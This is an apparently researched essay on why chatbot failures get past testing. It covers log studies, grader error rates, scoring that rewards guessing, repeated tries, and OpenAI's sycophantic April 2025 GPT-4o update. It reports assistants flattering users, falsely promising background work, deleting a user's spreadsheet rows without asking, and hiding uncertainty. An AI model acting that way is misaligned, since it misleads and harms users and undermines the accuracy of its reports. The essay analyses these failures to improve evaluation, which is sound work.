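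WildChat is not typical either. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared it with private logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat's users resemble Copilot's most active ones. By the end of the study period, in the second half of 2024, 55.3% of WildChat conversations asked the model to generate text, compared with 11.6% on Copilot. Simple factual lookups made up 16.6% of WildChat and 49.2% of Copilot. An average failure rate for WildChat therefore gives a lot of weight to writing and little to quick questions.

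A few unusual uses can also make up a large share of the data. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, sampled 26,958 English conversations from the extended collection. In 4,335 of them, people used versions of a viral 2023 prompt that makes ChatGPT write descriptions for the image generator Midjourney. Another 1,654 apparently came from someone running an automated character called Zexy in group chats for the game Blockman Go. Together they make up 22% of the sample, though few testers would have thought of either in advance. The Midjourney prompt also seems to have often produced descriptions that did not match what the user had specified. Potts and Sudhof left both groups out of most of their analysis, which makes sense for describing typical users but excludes the Midjourney conversations, where failures may be concentrated.

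Developers' own logs are larger and more recent, but companies limit what even their own staff can read. Anthropic's researchers use a tool called Clio, in which a language model labels each conversation, groups similar ones and summarises each group, so the researchers work mainly from counts and summaries. This protects users' privacy but makes it hard to go back to a puzzling case and check whether the grader was right.

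### Conversations in which the user's mood worsened

OpenAI has searched its private logs for faults that nobody had listed beforehand. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) used reasoning models to find past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened, then judge whether the assistant had caused this. These conversations were roughly twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour.

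Most violations may still happen in conversations without a worsening mood. If 10% of conversations showed a worsening mood, for example, they would account for only about 18% of the conversations with violations. Sheahan doesn't publish the share of conversations with a worsening mood or the overall rate of violations, so the real split is unknown.

Sheahan describes the method as a way to find faults in "long-tail, unexpected situations we may not already test for", but several of the published examples begin with ordinary requests. One user felt a strong earthquake and asked where its epicentre was, as people do after any noticeable tremor. The assistant confidently gave the location and magnitude of a different, much weaker earthquake, and repeated its answer when the user objected. It made this mistake because it relied on out-of-date sources. No fixed test set could have contained that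 particular earthquake, but one could easily include questions about events of the past hour. Whether this input was untested therefore depends on how narrowly one defines the region of inputs it belongs to.

In another conversation, the assistant promised to work on something in the background and gave delivery times, though it could not work that way. The user waited several hours and asked it to hurry before it admitted that it could not do the work. Sheahan does not say what the work was, but asking an assistant to produce something is not unusual. A test could include the same request and pass the first reply, unless the grader knew that the assistant could not keep its promise.

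The third example is a request for an Excel macro, a small program inside a spreadsheet, to delete data under certain conditions. It was unclear from the request whether the macro should delete particular cells or whole rows. Without asking first or providing a backup, the assistant wrote code that deleted whole rows, and the user reported losing all their data. Everyday requests like this one are often ambiguous. A grader who checked only that the code ran would probably have passed it. The wrong assumption became clear only when the user ran the macro and described the result.

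OpenAI may have tested all three kinds of request and missed the fault for another reason, but Sheahan does not report what its tests contained. The examples also cannot show how many failures begin with ordinary requests, because Sheahan chose them to illustrate a range of faults. Some of the other examples are stranger, such as a conversation in which the assistant helped a user who wanted to make a girl cry.

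The number of faults found also depends on the grader. In conversations that human experts had assessed, GPT-5 detected more of the real faults than OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, o3 and o1. Running the same search with o1, which was then about a year old, would probably have made ChatGPT look more reliable than it was.

### Failures that users do not notice

A search that starts with unhappy users misses people who are satisfied with a wrong answer. Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to count those cases too in an earlier study, *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 grade 100,000 English WildChat conversations, and it marked 63% as containing some kind of failure. In 79% of the conversations it marked, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Another 12% had visible failures, which the user signaled with a complaint or correction, for example,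 and 9% had both kinds.

The 79% figure is high partly because in 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message, and so had no chance to object to the reply. Among longer conversations, the invisible share falls to 50%. The most common type of invisible failure is what the researchers call "the walkaway", in which the user stops replying before the problem is solved. A user who leaves because the answer was good enough looks much the same in a log, so the grader has to judge from the answer alone.

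The viral Midjourney prompt may also have raised the overall rate. In the researchers' later sample, the prompt appears only before October 2024, when it made up about a quarter of conversations. The 100,000 conversations come from the same period and probably include many more examples of it.

When Potts and Sudhof had two models read whole transcripts, the models agreed on the failure label 86% of the time. Agreement rose to 94% when three models first marked each transcript for 63 signals, such as a user expressing frustration, and the two final graders saw only a report of those signals. However, both graders read the same report, so neither can find a fault that it omits. High agreement shows that the graders interpret the report alike, but they could both be wrong. Human graders also disagree. When Hicke and Tomlinson asked two people whether each conversation in a deliberately varied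 sample had completed the user's task, the two gave the same answer only 62% of the time.

To see how many of the failures were due to the older models, Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to four newer ones. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original replies to under 10%, so most of the old failures seem to have come from requests that a better model could handle. The size of the fall is uncertain because Opus 4.6 graded its own replies and those of similarly capable models, and it may not recognise mistakes in these replies. Some behaviours also persisted. Graders marked 39.5% of the original replies for going ahead without asking for clarification, compared with 21.7% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The spreadsheet macro is an example of this behaviour.

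Researchers can also find failures by asking users. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) reports on 194 ChatGPT conversations submitted by 25 students at an American university, who also noted what they had wanted and how it went. By the students' accounts, 23.1% of the conversations failed, even though the average satisfaction score was 4.19 out of 5. The students chose which conversations to submit and could not report errors they had not noticed, but the result suggests that satisfaction ratings miss many failures that users will describe when asked.

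### Rates within topics and shares of failures

In *Who's in Charge?*, an Anthropic study, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for exchanges that might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over personal decisions. Severe distortion of beliefs, such as confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and the other two severe forms were rarer. With moderate cases included, the rate for any of the three was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% for both health and society, and below 1% for software development.

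These are rates within each topic. Software development made up about 40% of conversations, so at a rate just under 1%, it would produce about as many cases as relationships and lifestyle would if that topic made up 5% of conversations. The software rate may also be low partly because a first filter removed conversations that looked purely technical before the detailed grading. In a validation test, the filter kept almost 90% of the conversations that should have gone through.

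Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave the moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average, so a search for worsening moods would tend to miss these conversations. But the study measured potential harm more than actual harm. Signs that a user had acted on a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate because people may not return to say what happened.

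Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives enough information to calculate a topic's share of failures as well as its failure rate. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept those from about 639,000 different users, and found roughly 38,000 in which someone wanted personal guidance. A grading model found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations and in 25% of those about relationships, which made up 12% of the total. The other figures below are calculated from these three percentages.

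| Topic of guidance | Share of guidance conversations | Rate of sycophancy | Share of sycophantic conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 12% | 25% | about 33% |
| All other topics | 88% | about 7% | about 67% |

Relationship advice therefore accounted for almost three times as much of the sycophancy as its share of guidance conversations would predict, though two-thirds of the sycophancy occurred in other topics. Spirituality had an even higher rate, 38%, but fewer cases, so it must have made up less than about 8% of guidance conversations. A developer who wanted to prevent the most cases would start with relationships, as Anthropic did, even though the failure rate there was lower. Both are ordinary subjects for a chatbot. These figures cover only requests for guidance, so they exclude sycophancy in other conversations, such as feedback on a business plan.

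Anthropic then studied how users pushed back in such conversations and built artificial relationship scenarios for training. Both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were tested by having them continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other topics. Anthropic cannot say how much of this came from the new training data, but the result suggests that training on one common topic can reduce failures on others.

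Harder tasks fail somewhat more often than easy ones. In its January *Economic Index* report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) estimated a success rate of 66% for tasks that require a college degree and 70% for those that require less than a high school education. Users tend to bring tasks they expect Claude to complete, which probably narrows the gap. Claude itself judged whether it had succeeded, so the absolute rates are less reliable than the comparison.

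In their study of AI fluency, Potts and Sudhof found a much larger contrast between users, with failures in 64% of the most skilled users' conversations and 24% of the least skilled users'. The skilled users brought more complex tasks and were much more likely to make failures visible. Among the least skilled, 85.6% of failures were invisible. The measurements of skill and failure are not independent, because the graders judged skill from the same transcripts, and correcting the assistant counts as both a sign of skill and evidence of a failure. Since highly skilled users were rare, they would account for a smaller share of failures than their high rate might suggest.

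The best evidence that rare subjects cause more errors comes from *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), which took 7,919 people, places and other subjects from real chatbot conversations and had 15 models write about each one. The models made more false statements about the half of these subjects that had no Wikipedia page, so that half produced most of the errors if each subject counts once. But users ask about some subjects far more often than others. A popular film with a Wikipedia page may come up a thousand times as often as a village without one, so weighting the subjects by the number of requests could reverse the result.

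### Who and what the logs leave out

None of these studies compares failure rates between languages, although language is an obvious place to look for gaps in testing. Most of the evidence also leaves out languages such as Tagalog. Potts and Sudhof used only English conversations, which make up 46% of the original WildChat. Sheahan's graders worked in several languages, but the published results are not broken down by language.

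Other exclusions also remove unusual inputs. Potts and Sudhof dropped jailbreak attempts, sexual requests and messages too ambiguous to classify before drawing their sample of 100,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues removed users with malicious aims. OpenAI could analyse only conversations from people whose settings allowed it, and Ojewale and colleagues told students not to submit anything sensitive. Each decision is reasonable, but together they probably make the remaining failures look more ordinary than those in the full traffic.

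The graders may have a similar effect. A model grader can easily spot a wrong date or an ignored instruction, but it may accept a plausible error in an obscure branch of tax law. If graders miss more errors in unfamiliar subjects, the failure rate measured from logs will be too low for the inputs that tests are most likely to omit. Researchers could check this by having specialists grade responses to a random sample of rare requests, including responses the model grader passed.

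### How much real use resembles the tests

Some studies compare what people ask with what tests contain, but don't examine failures. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) used surveys and usage logs to identify six common uses of language models, including summarising, reviewing work and structuring data. It found suitable benchmarks for four of these. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) found that climate benchmarks concentrate on science and looking up facts, while users want broader, more practical knowledge and structured explanations. Both studies found common requests that benchmarks cover poorly, so untested inputs are not necessarily rare.

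Kaur compared shared vocabulary and found that safety benchmarks also differ from ordinary use. A second comparison, using embeddings, gave almost the same result, with an average similarity of 0.19 among the benchmark prompts and 0.055 between those prompts and real queries. Neither figure measures the share of real requests that have no close match in the tests, because two large collections can have a low average similarity even if every real request closely matches one test prompt.

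*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) comes closer to connecting coverage with failures. It uses a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of recognisable concepts, then scores how well a benchmark covers each concept and how well the model performs on it. For a set of Chatbot Arena conversations, refusing inappropriate requests was among the concepts with the worst coverage, and password security was among those with the worst performance. However, the performance scores come from the benchmark's own prompts, so a concept that never appears there has no score. The method therefore cannot show whether models fail more often on what the benchmark omits.

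Even a test built from real conversations may not measure the faults that users encounter. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) gives the example of WildBench, a benchmark drawn from more than a million chatbot logs. WildBench includes conversation histories of up to five turns but scores only a single response against a checklist. Such a test could include the request that led to the false promise of background work but end before the promise failed. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of 14,727 real prompts, acknowledges that its checklists give no credit for good points they leave out. A checklist would likewise not penalise a fault it leaves out.

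Nobody appears to have identified real requests with no close match in the tests and checked whether models fail on them more often. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) uses a related design, dividing WildChat prompts by date, user group and region into 192 pairings to examine how models trained on one group of prompts perform on another. However, it measures distance from the training prompts, and a developer may have tested inputs that were absent from training, or trained on inputs that it never tested.

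Outsiders could make a rough attempt with public data. Potts and Sudhof have released their annotations of WildChat, and many benchmarks are free to download. A researcher could find the test prompts closest to each conversation, have people check the matches, and compare failure rates for requests with and without a match. If 30% of requests had no match, those requests would have to fail about 2.3 times as often as the rest to account for half of all failures. The results would describe public benchmarks and mostly outdated models. A study of current models would need a developer's private test prompts and its graded conversations, and no developer has published that comparison.

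## Failures on tested inputs: wrong scores and single tries

Even if a developer's tests contained a close match for every real request, failures could still get through. The grader may pass a bad answer, or the model may answer well on its one try in the test and badly when a user later sends the same prompt. Researchers can measure how often the grader is wrong by having people grade the answers again, and how often the model fails on a prompt by running it many times.

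### How often graders miss bad answers

Few developers can pay people to read every test answer, so many use a language model as the grader and check its grades against human labels on a sample. The grader can pass a harmful answer or flag a safe one, and four studies from October 2025 to May 2026 give enough detail to count both mistakes. *SARSteer* (2025) tests a defence for models that take audio input, *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) examines how the tense and language of a request affect safety, and *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ways of training models to be safe. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), by Hu, Wei and Atluri at Microsoft, compares GPT-5's labels with human labels on 1,250 replies, each labelled for four kinds of harm, for a total of 5,000 decisions.

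| Study | Decisions checked | Harmful answers missed | Safe answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SARSteer* | 500 | 3 of 186 (2%) | 43 of 314 (14%) |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 270 | 26 of about 194 (13%) | 10 of about 76 (13%) |
| *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* | 200 | 13 of 112 (12%) | 1 of 88 (1%) |
| Hu and colleagues | 5,000 | 76 of 146 (52%) | 233 of 4,854 (5%) |

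Some of these figures are calculated from others that the studies publish. For example, *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* gives a miss rate of 9.6% as a share of all 270 answers. The misses make up about 13% of the harmful answers.

The miss rates range from 2% to 52%, partly because the studies define harm differently. Hu and colleagues count even mild cases as harmful, and two-thirds of the harmful replies in their set were at the lowest severity level. Their grader also had trouble with context. Nearly half of its errors involved educational or explanatory text, and most of the others came from reacting to alarming words.

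Most of this is not visible in overall accuracy. The Microsoft grader was right in 93.4% of decisions, but a grader that labeled every case safe would have been right in 97.1%.

The way researchers choose the sample can also make a grader look better than it is. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* sampled 100 answers that the grader had called unsafe and 100 that it had called safe. Thirteen of the "safe" answers were unsafe. Suppose the grader flags only 5% of a larger set, and 13% of the answers it passes are again unsafe. About 17% of all answers are then unsafe, and the grader catches only 29% of them, compared with 88% in the balanced sample. In ordinary chat, far fewer than 13% of the passed answers would be unsafe, so neither figure applies there.

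Graders are more reliable when they have a reference answer to compare with each reply. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) gave its grader a summary of the unsafe answer. On 100 replies, the grader agreed with two human annotators 95% and 96% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 97% of the time. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) gave its graders no reference answer. They were unreliable on financial advice, though better on overt harm such as violence, and different graders often disagreed about the same reply. Developers can write reference answers only for faults they or others have thought of, so graders are probably least reliable on unexpected faults.

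The way an answer is written gives a grader little help in judging whether it is correct. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, collected 3,019 confident short answers from a small model that Apple lets other companies' apps run on its devices. Of these, 2,161 were wrong. They trained a classifier to pick out the wrong answers from 15 visible features, including length, hedging and stated confidence. It scored 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Larger models' wrong answers may be easier to spot, but a grader that doesn't know the right answer can easily pass a fluent wrong one.

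### Human raters and faulty answer keys

Human labels contain errors too. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists independently labelled 865 answer options in a medical test. They agreed in only 59.8% of cases on whether choosing an option could seriously harm a patient. Users also act as graders when a developer relies on their ratings, and in 2025 those ratings favoured a version of ChatGPT that flattered them.

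If the answer key is wrong, even a perfect grader gives the wrong mark. For *BenchBench* (2026), a study of tests written by language models, two people checked 146 questions and found fatal flaws in five. Their published rate of agreement implies that they agreed on only one of the five, so a single checker would probably have missed some. *HLE-Verified* (2026), an audit of the widely used Humanity's Last Exam, notes that nobody had systematically measured the errors in that test before.

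Google researchers found a much higher rate of flaws while building a new test. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that people find easy, in groups of close variants. After people had solved the main question in 251 groups, a further audit discarded 115 of those groups (46%) for reasons that included ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers, grading problems and variants that changed the task.

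This rate is probably much higher than in most published tests, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, and a question with a wrong answer key easily passes that filter. The same risk applies to any test that a developer builds from earlier failures.

Kelly and colleagues also had another model review the answers that their grader had failed, and it flagged about 3% of them as possibly right. They did not have it review the answers that the grader had passed, so the review can't show how often the grader passed a wrong answer, which is the mistake that matters most for failures after release.

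### How grader errors change a measured rate

The two kinds of mistake combine as follows:

measured rate = true rate × share of failures caught + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

The false-alarm rate is the share of good answers that the grader wrongly flags. Take a grader that catches 60% of failures and has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%:

| True failure rate | Measured rate | Share of flags that are false |
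|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5% | 14% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 0.56% | 89% |
| 0.01% | 0.51% | 99% |

At a true failure rate of 1%, the measured rate is close only because the grader's errors nearly cancel. In 100,000 answers, the grader misses 400 of the 1,000 failures and wrongly flags 495 good answers. At a true rate of 0.1%, the measured rate is more than five times the true rate. If a developer cut the true rate from 1% to 0.1%, the measured rate would fall by only about half.

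The Microsoft data includes a real case of errors cancelling out. Hu and colleagues also tried DeepSeek V3.1 as a grader, and it caught only about 47 of the 146 harmful cases. It also wrongly flagged about 74 others, which brought its estimated rate of harmful cases to 2.4%, close to the true 2.9%. GPT-5 caught 70 of the harmful cases, but its estimated rate was 6.1%. Someone comparing only these rates would have preferred DeepSeek V3.1, even though it missed more harmful cases.

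A very low measured rate shows that false alarms are rare. In OpenAI's replay study, the grader flagged about 0.8 of every 100,000 GPT-5.2 replies for extremism, so its false-alarm rate for extremism can hardly have been much higher. But the measured rate doesn't show whether the grader caught nearly all the extremist replies or only one in ten.

If a developer knows how often the grader errs, the formula can be turned round:

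true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (share caught − false-alarm rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The 2025 paper estimates the grader's error rates from a sample that people have also labelled, and includes the uncertainty of those estimates in the final margin of error.

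For rare failures, that uncertainty can be larger than the failure rate itself. With a measured rate of 0.56%, the correction gives the true rate of 0.1% if the developer uses the correct false-alarm rate of 0.5%, but gives 0.27% if the developer uses 0.4%. People would have to label a great many good answers to tell those two false-alarm rates apart. In a sample of 1,000 good answers, the grader would make about five false alarms on average, but anything from two to nine would be unsurprising.

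Comparing two models is harder still, because a grader may be better at spotting one model's mistakes than the other's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) scored graders by the share of correct answers they pass minus the share of wrong answers they pass. A perfect grader scores 1 and a random one scores 0. On biology questions, the grader Mistral Large scored 0.38 for answers from one model and 0.09 for answers from another.

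In one of the subjects Fiedler tested, correcting both models' scores with the same grader error rates made the better model look worse, and the result appeared to be highly certain. In mathematics, two models were within 0.3 percentage points of each other, but the uncorrected grades from Mistral Large put the worse one 4.6 points ahead. A new model could therefore appear safer than the old one because the grader has more trouble recognising its failures. Using separate human labels for each model reduces this risk, but removes much of the saving from using an automatic grader.

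### Scoring that rewards a confident guess

A scoring rule can encourage a fault even when the grader applies it correctly. Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that common scoring rules reward confident guesses. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting doubt.

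Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. One responds "I don't know" to the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses on those 30, gets six right and scores 76, but also makes 24 false statements. If the test deducted one point for each wrong answer, the second model would score 52. Under that rule, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above one half. More generally, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points, guessing raises the expected score only when that chance is above t.

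This kind of miss is an unmeasured behaviour. The test contains the question, and the grader correctly marks the guess as wrong, but a confident falsehood gets the same score as an honest refusal to guess. Fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty were among the most common faults in OpenAI's replay, which fits the argument, but the replay did not test whether scoring rules caused them.

Pandey and colleagues found that the Apple model guessed very confidently. When asked to rate its confidence in factual answers from 0 to 100, it gave 98.8 on average, although most of the answers were wrong. On 110 questions with a false premise, such as questions about things that don't exist, it confidently made up an answer 69% of the time. It almost never refused answerable questions. A test with only answerable questions would not have revealed that it makes up answers when the premise is false.

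The rule for counting missing verdicts can also affect a score. The grader for *RAG-Safety-Bench* returned no verdict on 5% of 6,920 replies, and the researchers counted these as not matching the unsafe answer. If some of them did match, the published rate of unsafe answers is too low. Reading a sample of these replies would quickly show whether that is the case.

### Repeating the same prompt

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good answer once and a bad one later. A model that fails on a prompt once in 50 tries, on average, has a 94% chance of passing all of three tries and a 13% chance of passing all of 100.

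In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) ran each of 90 safety prompts three times and then 100 times on GPT-4o and three smaller models. On all four models, fewer prompts looked free of failures after 100 tries than after three. This is nearly inevitable, because extra tries give each prompt more chances to produce a failure.

However, trying each prompt only once does not bias the average failure rate. If a developer tests many prompts this way, some of the unreliable ones will fail. In Broadwater's preliminary runs with a small model, the average was already above zero after a single try. But one try per prompt can't show how the failures are spread. A 2% failure rate may mean that every prompt fails one time in 50, or that one prompt in 50 always fails. A user who asks again will probably get a good answer in the first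 case, but not in the second.

The definition of failure can affect the measured failure rate more than the number of tries does. Of 9,000 answers from each model, Broadwater's grader marked 5.4% as harmful for Google's small Gemma model and 1.3% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. When Broadwater also counted other failures to refuse and incoherent text, the rates rose to 19.5% and 7.8%.

*Humanity's First Exam* measures whether models stay correct across both repeated tries and small changes to the question. Its 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants, on tasks such as counting objects in a picture or following simple rules. Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times on 18 models. From these runs, they calculated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, 16 in all. Inconsistency lowers this score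 sharply, because the score is the product of the figures for the four questions, and a question answered correctly in five of six runs has only a one-in-three chance of four right answers in a row.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% on the 16-try measure, where the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. But all five were right at least once in every family, so a test that counted only the best of several tries would have shown no problem.

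The fall from about 97% to 86% is smaller than it would be if failures were independent, because they are concentrated in a few questions. If each try independently had a 3% chance of failing, a model would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, so a single try would have exposed them.

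Almost all of GPT-6.2 Astra's failures were of this kind. It was right at least once in four tries on 97.9% of questions and right all four times on 97.5%. With less time to reason, it became much less consistent. Its single-try score fell by only three points, to 94.9%, but the share of questions it got right on all 16 tries fell by 18 points, to 74.3%.

For a model like Astra, testing a single question once misses more failures on close variants of that question than on repeated tries of it. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four questions. A developer who tested one question from such a family would miss the fault three times in four. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which produced 78 failures, compared with 11 for the other three questions combined.

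These scores do not estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already failed, though nearly all the models they evaluated came out later. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, so the results apply less to text conversations. Individual raters got 90.8% of the original questions right in one attempt without tools, which is below the best models' single-try scores. Nobody measured how people would do with 16 tries.

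Repeated tries can also help a grader that has no answer key. Pandey and colleagues asked the Apple model each question five times and treated disagreement between the answers as a warning. Disagreement separated right answers from wrong ones with scores of 0.75 and 0.79 on two sets of questions, while no signal from a single answer scored above 0.68. When the system declined to answer whenever the tries disagreed, confidently invented answers fell from 75% to 3%. This method takes several times as much computing, leaves more questions unanswered, and cannot detect an error that the model makes every time.

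### Serious errors in a few medical questions

The errors in the clinical study by Wind and colleagues were mostly consistent ones of this kind. They gave 200 multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 publicly released models. Before the models answered, a radiologist marked which wrong options could lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement if a doctor acted on them. Without reference material, the models were right 73.5% of the time on average and chose one of these high-risk options 12% of the time.

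On each of 15 questions, more than half of the models made a high-risk error. On one of these, all 34 models were wrong and 33 chose a high-risk option. The 15 questions made up 7.5% of the test but accounted for about 46% of all the high-risk errors, based on adding up the published counts.

Repeated tries would have revealed little more. For about two-thirds of the high-risk errors, the model gave much the same answer whenever the researchers asked again. In a separate experiment with eight models, taking the most common of up to 20 answers changed the rates by less than one percentage point. In groups of three models, all three chose the same wrong option on an average of 5.9% of questions, so agreement between models is weak evidence that an answer is safe.

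The test already contained these questions, and one try was enough to expose most of the errors. A developer who looked only at average accuracy could still miss them, because that score doesn't measure how serious an error is. A dangerous mistake that almost every model makes lowers it no more than a harmless one. A report listing the questions with the most harmful mistakes would have shown the problem without extra testing.

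The study shows how failures can be concentrated within a test, but not how common they are in hospitals. Its questions are text-only, while radiologists work from images. The two radiologists disagreed, so a different expert's labels could change both the 12% and the list of worst questions. When nearly every model chooses the same "wrong" option, the answer key is also worth rechecking.

### How much of the gap these errors could explain

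A grader that misses failures can make a model's failure rate look lower in testing than in real use. If the grader raises no false alarms, the true rate is the measured rate divided by the share of failures it catches. The true rate is therefore 1.7 times the measured one if the grader catches 60% of failures, and 2.1 times if it catches 48%, as GPT-5 did in the Microsoft study. For missed failures alone to explain a tenfold gap between testing and use, the grader would have to miss 90% of them. That seems unlikely for a well-defined fault such as explicit violence, but quite possible for one that the grading instructions don't describe. False alarms have the opposite effect and can make the failure rate look higher in testing than in real use.

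If the same grader marks both the test answers and the real ones, as in OpenAI's replay, and misses the same share of bad answers in each, its misses create no gap between the two results. A gap appears when someone else, such as a user or a journalist, notices a bad answer that the grader passed.

Testing a prompt only once explains less of the difference in average failure rates, but it helps more to explain why a particular prompt that passed the test later fails in public. If a million people ask a question that the model gets wrong once in 1,000 tries, about 1,000 of them will get a bad answer, even though the model would almost certainly pass a single test of that question.

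None of these studies traces a failure after release back to a test answer that a grader wrongly passed. Most of the grader checks also use deliberately harmful requests, so they reveal little about how often graders miss a false tax rule or a broken spreadsheet formula. People could check a random sample of passed answers, but it would have to be large. Suppose a grader correctly flags 0.6% of all answers as failures, and a person who reads a random 1,000 of the rest finds four more. The best estimate is that the grader misses 40% of failures, but with only four cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 15% to 63%.

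## Three ChatGPT updates that went wrong in ordinary conversations

We can't explain why a fault got through testing without knowing what the tests contained, and developers rarely publish that. OpenAI has published at least part of the history of three faults that appeared in everyday ChatGPT conversations: flattery after an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, calculations presented as web searches, and increasingly frequent mentions of goblins.

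### The flattering GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025, and OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in about a year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that staff prepare such an update by testing many small changes separately, combining them into one model and checking the combination. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The ratings cover several qualities, including whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

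The April update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of the user and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement from a few days earlier, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

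A small shift in the weights used to score replies can change which reply wins. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candid reply scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for how much users like it, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.95. The candid reply wins by 0.82 to 0.75 if liking counts for 20% of the total, but the flattering one wins by 0.80 to 0.74 if liking counts for 40%. In this example, the flattering reply wins once liking counts for more than about 31%, and further training then pushes the model towards flattery.

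The combined model went through four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test sets | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Sessions with in-house experts | How the model felt to people who knew OpenAI's rules for it well | Some unease about tone and style |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide and health | No problem reported |
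| Trial on a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

The trial is the most informative of the four because participants brought their own requests, so it sampled the same kind of traffic in which the fault later appeared. OpenAI doesn't say how many people took part, but the trial was probably large enough to include the fault. If just one reply in 100 had been clearly sycophantic, the chance of finding none in 1,000 replies would be about 1 in 23,000.

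The trial missed the flattery because of what OpenAI measured. A flattered user may well give a thumbs-up, prefer the flattering reply in a side-by-side comparison and come back more often. Thumbs ratings were also part of the new training reward, so training had pushed the model towards replies that earn a thumbs-up. Good ratings in the trial showed that this had worked, but they were poor evidence that the replies were better. The trial could have exposed the fault without any new inputs if someone had graded the same replies for flattery.

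The users' approval was probably sincere. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and advertised its lower rate of hallucination. Many users had become attached to GPT-4o and complained that the new model did not behave like it socially. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon announced that paying users would get GPT-4o back. The April update was long gone by then, so this attachment is not evidence about that version, but it suggests that users' affection for a model depends little on its accuracy. The thumbs-ups that Claude's users gave to potentially belief-distorting conversations suggest the same.

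Before the release, OpenAI had to weigh the experts' unease against the good results. It went ahead because trial users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems, such as a model mirroring its user, but new versions did not have to pass a test based on any of this work.

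The expert testers' remarks may seem more significant in hindsight than they were. The testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI doesn't say how often they have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If they have such doubts about most updates, the doubts are little help in identifying the bad ones.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model uncritically praised virtually any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans. Goldman's *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (2025) quotes Altman's admission that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying". On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation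 begins, and on Monday it started to restore the previous version of the model.

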